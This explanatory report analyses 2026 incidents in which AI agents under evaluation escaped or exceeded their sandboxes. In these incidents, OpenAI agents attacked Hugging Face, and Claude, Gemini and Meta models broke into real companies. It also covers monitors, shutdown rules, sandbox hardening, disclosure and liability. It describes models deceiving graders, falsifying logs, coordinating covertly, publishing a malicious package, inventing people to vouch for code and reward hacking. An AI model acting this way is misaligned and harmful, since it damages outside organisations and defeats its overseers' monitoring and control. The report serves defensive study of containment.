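On 27 June the evaluation continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. Under the new rule, somebody would have to justify continuing. If the rule had covered the alert of 19 July and staff had used both half-hours in full, the evaluation would have stopped by 13:03, 100 minutes before the agents read the secrets. The rule would have been too slow on 11 July, when agents took 26 minutes to share Hugging Face's stolen credentials.

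It also leaves room for the mistake of 27 June, when a tired engineer could have dismissed a real alert as "only an evaluation". OpenAI is writing a list of behaviours that will require escalation, including attempts to cross a boundary and unauthorised coordination between runs, both of which occurred in June. If the list clearly applies to cyber evaluations too, an engineer will have less to decide.

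OpenAI had not finished its tools for stopping evaluations when it published the plan. One will find and halt workloads across the company by type, agent or task. Responders need it because they cannot stop a workload they don't know is running, as with the checkpoint that turned up on 29 July. OpenAI is also working on a system that ends an evaluation automatically if the people it pages don't respond.

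#### Would the new monitors have caught the July attack?

OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. No outsider has tested this, and OpenAI has published no results that would let anyone check it.

The main message board started on the evening of 8 July, more than two days before a Hugging Face server first disclosed its secrets. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. A monitor therefore had many chances to notice the activity, and OpenAI says the models were highly explicit in their reasoning when they tried to deceive the automated graders.

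It's much easier to build a monitor for an attack that has already happened. OpenAI says hindsight has made it better at finding this kind of behaviour in past runs. A fair test would also run the monitors on several weeks of ordinary research and count the false alarms. A monitor that raises fifty false alarms a night would also have caught the July attack, but its operators would probably have ignored the alert.

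A monitor also depends on accurate records. Agents had falsified short passages in about 7 percent of the records that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, but OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors ultimately receive.

Even a correct page might not have stopped the break-in. In June, OpenAI's staff received a correct alert and let the evaluation run. The claim is about detection, and whether the agents would have been stopped depends on the 30-minute rule and the unfinished shutdown tools.

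An outside assessment may test part of the claim. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will place six people at OpenAI for four months to study, among other things, whether the company's safeguards would detect a model working against it. They will have access to the monitoring systems and the behaviour those systems have flagged.

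Mother Jones objects that OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo can speak to and can withhold information for security or intellectual property reasons. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but considers the access weaker than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Under the agreement, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential details from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions.

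## Incidents where the environment was open by mistake

OpenAI's agents had to exploit a flaw in the package proxy to reach Hugging Face. In most of the other intrusions that AI developers disclosed in the summer of 2026, the models' test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, so they didn't have to break out of it.

Irregular, a company in Tel Aviv that measures the hacking skills of new models for their developers, ran these tests. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real systems during its evaluations.

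### Four intrusions by Claude models

After OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July, Anthropic searched 141,006 evaluation runs for such cases and found six in which its Claude models had broken into a total of three real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes them.

In each run, the model had to find a hidden flag in a fictional company's network. Anthropic had switched off its usual cyber filters and told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access. The model did have internet access, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular.

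One of the fictional companies had the same name as a real internet domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target, found the real company online and broke into it. The model took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. Its written reasoning shows that it recognised the company as real in all four runs, but it continued each time. According to a later assessment by Anthropic, the model also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

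Claude Mythos 5 caused harm less directly, by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. A document in its scenario told employees to install a Python package that did not exist, so the model used that name for its own. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that check new packages for malware. One system leaked credentials, which the model used to enter that company's database.

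The third model, an internal research model, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application. It stopped after noticing that the application ran in a cloud account unrelated to the exercise.

Anthropic halted its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its review began, and notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

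Anthropic's review also missed a January 2026 intrusion by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August among a set of overlooked runs, while collecting transcripts for METR, and disclosed it in September. OffSeq's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026) says that the model gained administrator access, changed settings and read personal information. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious.

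The January case means that unintended internet access in Irregular's tests went unnoticed for about six months.

#### Whether the models knew

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models, because the models had been misinformed. By September it had largely withdrawn that defence. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results the model had received during the attack, one at a time and without context, and the copies judged 79 percent of them to come from real systems. During the attack, the model had clearly said that the results came from real systems in only about 1 percent of its actions.

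Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with added evidence that the internet was real. Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge that it was real but did not significantly change its behavior. It abandoned its original route only when the results included an explicit statement that the host was live and on the public internet.

The research model may have stopped by luck, since it kept attacking in most of Anthropic's replays. Operators therefore can't count on a model to notice that the isolation has failed and stop. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

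### The same fault at OpenAI, Meta and Google

On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that its models had also reached the internet from one of Irregular's tests. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the case on 4 August, reporting that a model had attacked a real website whose domain matched the name of its fictional target. The model got in through what appeared to be a basic security weakness and used credentials it had found. Irregular paused the evaluations, and the affected parties were notified.

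Meta confirmed a similar case a day later. In a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta attributed the internet access to "a misconfiguration by Irregular" and said the model exploited a vulnerability in another company's service. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and cites an unnamed source who says it changed the company's internal systems. According to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*, Meta learned of the incident from Irregular and promised a full report.

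In May, Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three companies. Google first acknowledged this publicly on 18 September, when it confirmed a report in the Wall Street Journal. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* reports that Gemini guessed a password at a company that shared its name with the fictional target. It entered the other systems with credentials from public online repositories.

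ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports Google's argument that it did not need to announce the incident because its safety checks had worked. In each case Gemini had stopped before going further. This argument is weak because guessing a password and logging in to a stranger's system is already an intrusion. Anthropic's replays also suggest that a model that stops once may not stop the next time.

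Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the company's engineers normally check that a fictional name doesn't belong to a real company or website, but they missed this clash because the domain was obscure. Models from several customers then attacked the domain. It lacked common security measures, and Irregular says most leading models could easily have exploited it. Several of the developers' separate disclosures may therefore concern the same poorly protected organisation.

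Irregular also says the issue originated from a single evaluation scenario. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of the three July incidents involved a different scenario and only one depended on the name clash. The clash explains why models chose a particular victim, but they could reach victims only because the connection was open. The Record quotes a critic who objects that outside readers cannot falsify anything in Irregular's post.

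OpenAI also disclosed in September that one of its agents had been on an Australian Medicare portal in June, outside these tests. Its 4 August statement had covered only incidents at outside testers.

### Internet access on purpose at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a similar-looking incident in August, but the institute had deliberately connected its agents to the internet so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. UK AISI's *Incident Report* states that no agent escaped its sandbox. The results are therefore evidence of what models do with open access, but provide little evidence of how well a sandbox contains them.

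AISI tested seven models on two simulated networks in 122 runs. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

These numbers are too small to use as rates, and the actions they count are too closely connected. A single agent took most of the actions in one long sequence. Another agent left public messages on GitHub, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had described. GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's model had left in public.

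In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project, which it had apparently mistaken for part of its task. It invented people to vouch for the code and sent messages to the project's maintainers, but a human reviewer rejected the change. AISI found no resulting harm, though it admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff ended all the runs within an hour. The evaluation itself had no monitor.

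In *Incident Report*, Willison (2026) was most surprised that AISI ran these agents without any network sandboxing. AISI says it had detailed network controls in all its other evaluations. It had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It now requires a justification each time open access is used, and is building network controls into its simulated networks.

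Some prompts also contained an error that led agents to believe they could not solve the task within the rules. The error doesn't explain all the violations, because agents also broke the rules in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

A package mirror filled in advance could have supplied the tools without letting agents create accounts or contact strangers, but it would have made the test less realistic. In an interview with CTech, Irregular's executives defend realism by arguing that a real attacker uses every available tool. But a test can measure whether a model finds and uses the right tool without letting it publish code.

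### Ray clusters open to outsiders

Operators can also leave an environment open to outsiders. Ray, an open-source system developed mainly by Anyscale, spreads machine-learning work across many computers. For years, it ran the programs sent to it without requiring a login, so anyone who could connect to a cluster could run code on it.

Security researchers reported the missing login in 2023, and it was assigned CVE-2023-48022 with a severity score of 9.8. Anyscale disputed that it was a vulnerability, regarded it as a design decision, and issued no patch. Ray is designed to run the code it receives, and according to its documentation, operators were supposed to keep clusters on a trusted network.

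In March 2024, the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been using exposed Ray clusters for at least seven months, in a campaign it named ShadowRay. They mined cryptocurrency and could collect database passwords, cloud credentials and tokens for services such as OpenAI and Hugging Face. Oligo described a second wave in November 2025, in which attackers used compromised clusters to find and infect others. By then it counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, up from a few thousand, though many of them may never have been attacked.

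Anyscale was right that a firewall would have prevented the attacks, but it assumed that operators knew what they had exposed. The label "disputed" made them less likely to know, because some vulnerability scanners leave out disputed entries. Anyscale later released a tool for checking whether a cluster is open to the internet. Ray has also offered token-based logins since version 2.52 in late 2025, although operators had to turn them on.

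An AI laboratory needs a login on its Ray cluster even behind a firewall, because an agent in a sandbox next to an unprotected cluster could submit a job just as an outside attacker could.

### The cases compared

The last column lists the control that would most directly have prevented each incident. The OpenAI campaign of July is included for contrast.

| Case | What opened the way | Real systems reached | Control that would have stopped it |
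|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Flaw exploited in the package proxy | Hugging Face and others | Limits on the proxy's own connections |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Configuration error | One company's database | Blocked outgoing traffic |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Configuration error | PyPI, 15 scanning systems and a security company's database | Blocked outgoing traffic from every machine in the test |
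| Anthropic, research model | Configuration error | One company's web application | Blocked outgoing traffic |
| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | Configuration error | At least one outside system | Blocked outgoing traffic |
| OpenAI, test by Irregular | Configuration error | One website | Blocked outgoing traffic |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Configuration error | One company's systems | Blocked outgoing traffic |
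| Google, Gemini | Configuration error | Three companies' systems | Blocked outgoing traffic |
| UK AISI | Permitted access | GitHub, other online services and project maintainers | A tool mirror, or access limited to downloads |
| Ray clusters | No login by design, on an exposed network | The clusters themselves | A firewall or a required login |

In most of these cases, the models exploited weaknesses in their victims' systems. Patching the sandbox would have made a difference only in the first case, but the flaw there was unknown. In the seven rows marked as configuration errors, everyone involved believed the control was already in place.

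### What a check before the run can verify

Checking the environment is more reliable than watching for the behaviour, because the behaviour is rare and the open connection was there from the start of every affected run. Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after its evaluations. A 1 percent sample would have had about a 6 percent chance of including any of the six runs found in July.

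#### A connection test from inside

The simplest check is to run a few commands in the sandbox that try to contact an outside server belonging to the evaluator. Every attempt should fail. The test should try both the server's hostname and its IP address, and it should also try to reach the server through every service the sandbox can use.

Mythos 5 reached the internet with credentials it found during its task. The evaluator therefore has to repeat the test from every machine in the simulated network, including the targets, and not just from the one where the model starts. The evaluator also has to repeat it with every credential placed in the network for the model to find.

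Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation. The sandbox should be able to connect only to the model, and the keys for that connection should stay outside the sandbox. The check needs repeating because someone may change a firewall rule between runs.

A connection test can't detect an unknown flaw. OpenAI's environment would probably have passed an ordinary connection test in July, because the direct route to the internet was blocked. Anthropic therefore also asks testers to first let the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox, with instructions to stop and report if it gets out.

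#### A written scope

A written scope lists the systems that the model may attack, what it may do to them and which networks it must leave alone. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents specified which systems were in scope. AISI's prompt listed the permitted networks and several forbidden systems, but OpenAI notes that the prompt did not specify how agents could use the internet.

Anthropic now recommends phrasing limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. A false claim can do harm, because a model told it has no internet access has reason to treat every website as part of the exercise. An instruction still applies if the isolation fails.

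The model may not follow a statement of scope for long, though. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with a reminder of the scope, the model stopped 90 percent of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 percent of the time if three of its own turns came in between. These runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a sentence at the beginning is weak protection. The same list is more useful in a firewall, which can enforce it, and in a monitor that can end the run.

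#### Names that nobody else can own

Irregular intends to check its fictional names before each run, because someone could register a matching domain after the scenario is written. An evaluator can avoid the problem altogether by registering the domain or by using a name that ends in ".test". Internet standards reserve that ending for testing, so no real company can have such an address. But the ending also reveals to the model that it is in a test.

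The same applies to other public names. If Irregular had registered the missing Python package, Mythos 5 could not have published a version under that name. But separate names would not have stopped the research model, because it searched for its own targets.

#### A task with a solution

Before the run, someone should also confirm that the target is online and that the model can complete the task within the scope. In at least three of Anthropic's four incidents, the model could not reach its intended target. As with the unsolved ExploitGym tasks, a model that can't make progress on its task spends more effort on things outside the task. Anthropic's guidance for testers includes this check, and AISI is adding one.

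### Who is responsible when a contractor runs the test

In its statement, Meta attributes the error to Irregular. Anthropic says it is making repairs as if it alone were responsible, and lists several measures either company could have taken, including checking the connections and monitoring the logs.

Anthropic's position is the better starting point for a developer. Irregular built the environment and was best placed to close it, but the developers chose to provide models without their usual filters and knew the most about what those models could do. Anthropic also told its models, without checking, that they had no internet access. A developer whose model can run commands in a contractor's sandbox can usually test the connection there too, instead of relying on the contractor's word.

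Anthropic admits that its security work that spring had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, then resumed them under the new practices. It has asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards to accept those practices. OpenAI said in August that it would review how it agrees on scope with testers, approves internet access, handles credentials and decides when a test must stop.

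Time pressure is part of the problem. Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations before a release. The developer largely controls that schedule, so a contract that requires checks before each run also has to leave time for them.

These practices are voluntary. In a letter about the Meta incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) calls misconfigurations by testing partners "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and argues for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure rules. A disclosure rule would have made the most difference in Google's case, which became public about seven weeks after Irregular notified the affected laboratories.

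## What hardening costs and what it leaves open

Stronger isolation takes engineers, computing power and time away from research. Some critics also doubt that it addresses the cause of the July 2026 intrusion, either because they blame the models' behaviour or because they think OpenAI's sandbox was so poor that its failure is little evidence about well-built ones.

### Whether the models' behaviour was the real cause

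OpenAI at first saw the intrusion mainly as a security problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* now attributes it to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", meaning strategies their developer did not want.

The company's technical report traces the habit to training. One agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It got into the environment that stored the original, copied the answer and received a reward. Another had to give a social media post a particular update time, which the interface didn't allow, so it gained root access and changed the time. Training rewarded this kind of workaround too. OpenAI found that cheating and out-of-bounds probing became more common during training runs that contributed to the main model in the July attack.

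Hard tasks made the problem worse, since 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the 198 of 898 that no model had ever solved. Time may explain part of this effect, because an agent that solves its task quickly stops working and has nothing to ask the others. OpenAI lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the causes. One remedy would be to let an agent report that it is stuck without losing more reward than it would for a failed attempt.

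After the incident, OpenAI measured how often models compromised systems outside their task during ExploitGym. Its research evaluations had used short, generic instructions. Switching to the harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) and system prompt (the model's standing instructions) from OpenAI's products could reduce the rate more than 100-fold.

OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary. It gives neither the number of runs nor the original rate, and "can drop" may describe the best result rather than the average. OpenAI describes the harness as coming from ChatGPT in one passage of the report and from Codex, its coding agent, in another. It also changed the harness and the prompt together, so the figure doesn't separate their effects. The result still supports using such a prompt in evaluations, since the prompt takes almost no effort to add and need not stop a model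 from attacking its assigned target.

A hundredfold reduction doesn't support relaxing the sandbox, because it would still leave about seven of the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face. Seven agents would have made fewer attempts and had less to share, so the attack might well have failed. But finding the 14 user tokens and building the control program for Hugging Face's workers each took only one agent.

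More capable models may not solve the problem either. Anthropic says these models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, including ways around restrictions "nobody thought to write down". It has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to be helpful and finish a task.

The two explanations are also more closely connected than the dispute suggests. In both of OpenAI's training examples, the model learned from a weakness in its environment. Without the weakness, the attempt would have failed and earned no reward. Hardening a training environment therefore affects what a model learns as well as what it can reach.

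### Whether the sandbox was simply poor

TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion article by the chief executive of the software company Coder, argues that many sandboxes are badly built and easy to escape. It says the incident would have gone very differently in a properly configured sandbox. It defines "properly configured" using the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, a scoring system published in March 2026.

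The taxonomy divides a sandbox into seven layers and scores the strength of each from 0 to 4:

- 0: nothing enforces the restriction.
- 1: the code inside can ignore or get around it.
- 2: separate software enforces it, and only the operator can change it.
- 3: the kernel enforces it, and nobody can loosen it during the session.
- 4: the protected thing doesn't exist inside the sandbox, as when a sandbox has no network device.

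Strong protection in one layer doesn't make up for weak protection in another. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, by georgebuilds, scores E2B's microVMs 4 for isolation but 1 for credentials, because the agent can read the credentials freely. The taxonomy says the most common setup combines a strong virtual machine with an open network and readable credentials, which gives a false sense of security.

The TechRadar article tried to score OpenAI's environment but mostly could not, because the company's early statements left out too much. The technical report makes a fuller attempt possible. The scores below are estimates for the environment before the repair of 5 July. They follow the rules in *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, including the rule to choose the lower score when in doubt.

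| Layer | What OpenAI describes | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Compute isolation | A container on a virtual machine that other containers may have shared | 2 |
| Resource limits | No description | – |
| File system | A separate container for each run | 2 |
| Network | Rules enforced separately from the container, with access to the package proxy | 2 |
| Credentials | A shared proxy credential given to the agents | 0 |
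| Control of actions | Cyber safeguards switched off for the test | 0 |
| Monitoring | Records of the agents' runs, and network alerts | 2 |

The taxonomy uses these scores to rate protection against seven threats. Lateral movement counts as "addressed" if compute isolation and the network both score at least 2. Supply-chain compromise counts as addressed if the file system, network and monitoring all score at least 2. OpenAI's environment meets both conditions, yet its agents moved through the research network and planted a false image in the package proxy's cache. The other five threats are rated as partly covered in that environment.

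The ratings are too generous because the taxonomy scores the barrier around a sandbox but not the services the sandbox can still use. A known bypass would lower the network score to 1, but the score could not account for the proxy's flaws before someone found them. The credentials score has a similar weakness. It could have risen from 0 to 4 when OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads, provided the sandboxes contained no other credentials, yet agents were on the internet again within two days.

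Another problem with the taxonomy is that a combination of products gets only the highest individual score at each layer. Two independent network filters therefore score no better than one, although OpenAI's new design relies on having two.

The TechRadar article identifies two more gaps. The taxonomy has no score for the response after containment fails, such as shutting down agents and replacing credentials, and its monitoring score doesn't measure how quickly a warning reaches a person. Both gaps mattered in July. The agents got out through the package proxy, which was outside the sandbox. The article wrongly describes the proxy as a service inside the sandbox that the agents went around.

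The taxonomy is still a useful checklist. Its project also includes a program that tests a sandbox from the inside, which matters because most of the published product scores come from documentation. Version 1.0 is awaiting community review, according to its author.

OpenAI's stronger sandbox was a better test of the "poor sandbox" argument. After July, the company cut most of the connections between its research environment and the internet but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication services. It then used a great deal of computing power to have AI agents attack the new setup. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company as saying that the agents found vulnerabilities in "almost every one of these services", which gave them limited internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* also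 reports escapes from hardened virtual machines and communication between isolated tasks.

The security company CrowdStrike, which advised OpenAI after the July incident, says in *Secure Agent Harness Execution* that none of its own offensive agents has escaped and that it uses seven independent layers of control. This record is hard to compare with OpenAI's because it depends on how capable the agents were and how hard they tried to get out.

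The article is probably right that a better sandbox would have changed the events of July. But OpenAI's experience suggests that configuring a sandbox properly once is not enough. In September, after the first round of hardening, a configuration error let another research model reach the internet.

### What isolation costs research

The most visible loss is package access, because by October OpenAI had decided to train its frontier models without internet access. Someone has to stock the offline environment and repair the tasks that fail in it. Amazon's test suggests that most coding tasks should still work offline, but browsing research is harder to move. MicroVMs add little further burden except for work on GPUs, which are harder to share.

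The engineering effort is harder to estimate. Besides rebuilding a cluster and moving its research sandboxes into microVMs, OpenAI began replacing the encryption keys on the affected models and required a review for each model's restart. A laboratory that built the same isolation in advance would avoid much of this work, since part of it was repairing damage.

OpenAI also lost time by stopping work. It announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It paused again after the September incident. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that reinforcement learning and internal use of OpenAI's frontier models resumed on 1 October. The two pauses total about 25 days, although they covered different work.

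Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) argues that pauses in AI research, export controls and limits on who may use a model are futile, because they mostly work within one country and any lead US companies have is only a few months. This is a serious objection to pausing as a way to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. But OpenAI paused for a narrower purpose, to stop its own agents from attacking outsiders while it repaired the barriers, and that works even if no competitor pauses.

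The essay helps explain why a laboratory would hesitate. If its lead is three months, 25 days uses up more than a quarter of it. That is a reason to harden environments before an incident, when the work can go on alongside training.

### From an evaluation cluster to model weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so laboratories usually try to protect them more carefully than the sandboxes where they test models.

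The two can be connected, because the agents that took over OpenAI's cluster on 19 July also obtained credentials for its secrets store and its software build system. OpenAI doesn't report that they used this access to copy weights or alter software, and it doesn't say whether the credentials would have allowed either.

The company did lock down the weights of the models involved. By late July, it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the main one, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). This makes it harder for anyone, including another agent, to run that model again.

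RAND, a US research institute, set out five security levels in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level describes the attackers a laboratory at that level should be able to withstand.

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state hacking organisations in their routine operations |
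| 5 | The most capable states in their highest-priority operations |

As TechRadar points out, these levels concern the theft of weights, not whether a sandbox can contain an agent. The distinction matters less when an agent can move from the sandbox to the systems that protect the weights. An agent under evaluation already runs code inside the company, so it most closely matches an insider, at level 3 in RAND's scheme. An agent that can also find zero-days may require defences from a higher level.

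The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) similarly advises treating every agent as a "bounded, privileged insider identity". For a laboratory, this means giving the evaluation cluster its own cloud account and secrets store. The systems that store weights or build software should not accept credentials or files from that cluster.

### Finding flaws before the agents do

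OpenAI plans to make the AI agents that attack its systems a permanent part of its defences, and wants them to test the important boundaries continually. Accidental gaps often appear when several harmless-looking changes combine, and a yearly inspection could leave such a gap open for months.

Its first large campaign had mixed results. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and misconfigured services, then used them to escape sandboxes and reach the live internet. The Tribune quotes OpenAI's conclusion that it found no route that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This conclusion allows for difficult routes and for easy ones that the monitors would notice. For the easy routes, safety depends on stopping the agent in time.

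OpenAI may have been too slow to pause a run in September. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI detected the escape on 20 September within minutes, but that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. Under OpenAI's August plan, staff should have paused such a run within about an hour. The company says it has since improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

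The monitors need outside checks too. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. An agreement for outside inspection should therefore include a second visit to verify them.

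This testing runs agents that try to escape, so it needs a second sandbox around the first. A laboratory should also repeat the tests for each more capable model, which may find flaws that the previous one missed.

#### A fix that nobody had released

OpenAI's campaign also exposed a weakness in ordinary patching. The agents found a flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool used by Node.js, Bun and Envoy, which are popular programs for running web services. An attacker could exploit the flaw to run code on an affected system by sending it malicious data.

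Brotli's developers had corrected the mistake in their source code in February, before anyone knew it created a vulnerability. They did not release a new version, so an operator who installed every official update would still have had the flaw months later. After OpenAI reported the vulnerability, they published fixed versions and a notice.

A lab can reduce this risk by following source-code changes in the components closest to its untrusted code and testing fixes before they are released. Few operators could do this for all their software. Removing components from the sandbox's reach is often easier, and it also protects against flaws that nobody has fixed.

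### Telling the people affected

OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents since it began reviewing past runs, according to The Straits Times. Some may have had little to repair, but an organisation can only check its own logs if it knows what to look for.

Private notices don't help other defenders, and OpenAI's public record appears much shorter than what it has disclosed privately. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* describes the state's claim that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents but told investigators about more than 80. The higher figure doesn't mean that 80 attacks succeeded, as the article notes. Smaller incidents are still useful evidence because the first signs of the July attack were also small.

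Delaying disclosure can be justified while a product has no fix. Forlini criticises the piecemeal disclosure in July and notes that OpenAI first named Artifactory on 28 July. But JFrog had published its first fixes only the day before, and naming Artifactory earlier could have directed attackers to an unpatched product. This reason for delay no longer applies once a fix is available.

At a Senate hearing on 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, asked companies and the government to share more about incidents and how well safeguards work. He also explained that agents often take too many actions, too quickly, for people to supervise in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). Outsiders can't judge whether this monitoring works if they see only the incidents a company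 chooses to describe.

### Who is legally responsible

Schneier asked in August why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compared the incident with the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that spread beyond its author's control.

An important difference is that Robert Morris designed his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI intended its agents to stay inside the sandbox. An appeals court upheld Morris's conviction because he had intended the unauthorised access, even if he had not intended the damage.

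That doesn't settle the question, because under the doctrine of wilful blindness a defendant who deliberately avoids confirming something can count as knowing it. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) explains this doctrine and says that no court has yet considered criminal liability for autonomous hacking by AI agents. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) raise the same question about Anthropic's incidents in *AI Gone Rogue*.

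A criminal case over the July incident seems weak on the public evidence. A prosecutor could point to the warnings OpenAI had received. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* adds that the ExploitGym paper, whose authors included OpenAI staff, had reported in May that agents looked for targets other than the assigned one. But knowing that agents misbehave in a test is different from knowing that they will break into another company, and the decision to continue after the June alert looks more like poor judgement than deliberate blindness. A similar incident now would be harder to excuse, because every developer knows what can happen.

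British law has a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* notes that the basic offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires intent to gain unauthorised access. The law firm considers the Act less straightforward to apply if the fault was negligence or recklessness in containing the system.

#### Civil claims and investigations

Civil law offers other ways to hold a developer responsible. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the attack foreseeable and blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. In a statement quoted by SDP Noticias' *California demanda a OpenAI por ciberataque de agentes de IA* (2026), OpenAI replied that it has made a thorough and transparent effort to understand the problem, notify those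 affected and strengthen its safeguards. No court has tested the allegations.

California is seeking $2,500 from each of two defendants for every proven violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI, though a court could count violations differently. The state is also seeking an injunction, which could matter much more than the money if it changes how OpenAI runs its tests.

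The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency sent them formal demands for information in mid-October. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*, each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards and marketing. The FTC can sue over unfair or deceptive practices, so a lab's public claims about its sandbox may become evidence if the sandbox fails.

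Republican Senator Josh Hawley gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hawley called it reckless to continue testing after detecting the agents' behaviour. *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (ABC News, 2026) describes separate requests for information by senators from both parties. The 30 September hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

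#### Two standards of liability

Hawley's proposed law would make companies liable for the actions of agents they design recklessly. Prosecutors could also charge a company that knows its agents can commit crimes and fails to create reasonable safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Under this standard, records of isolation checks, red-team results and prompt shutdowns would help a laboratory defend itself. A company that had taken reasonable care might owe no damages if its agents escaped through an unknown flaw.

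FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has suggested a broader rule that would make developers who instruct agents in cybersecurity tests liable for any harm from resulting hacks. If the rule applied regardless of care, a developer would have to pay even when a zero-day defeated a well-built sandbox. That would give developers a financial reason to look for flaws that a reasonable inspection would miss, or to run fewer dangerous tests. With fewer tests, they would know less about what a model can do before releasing it.
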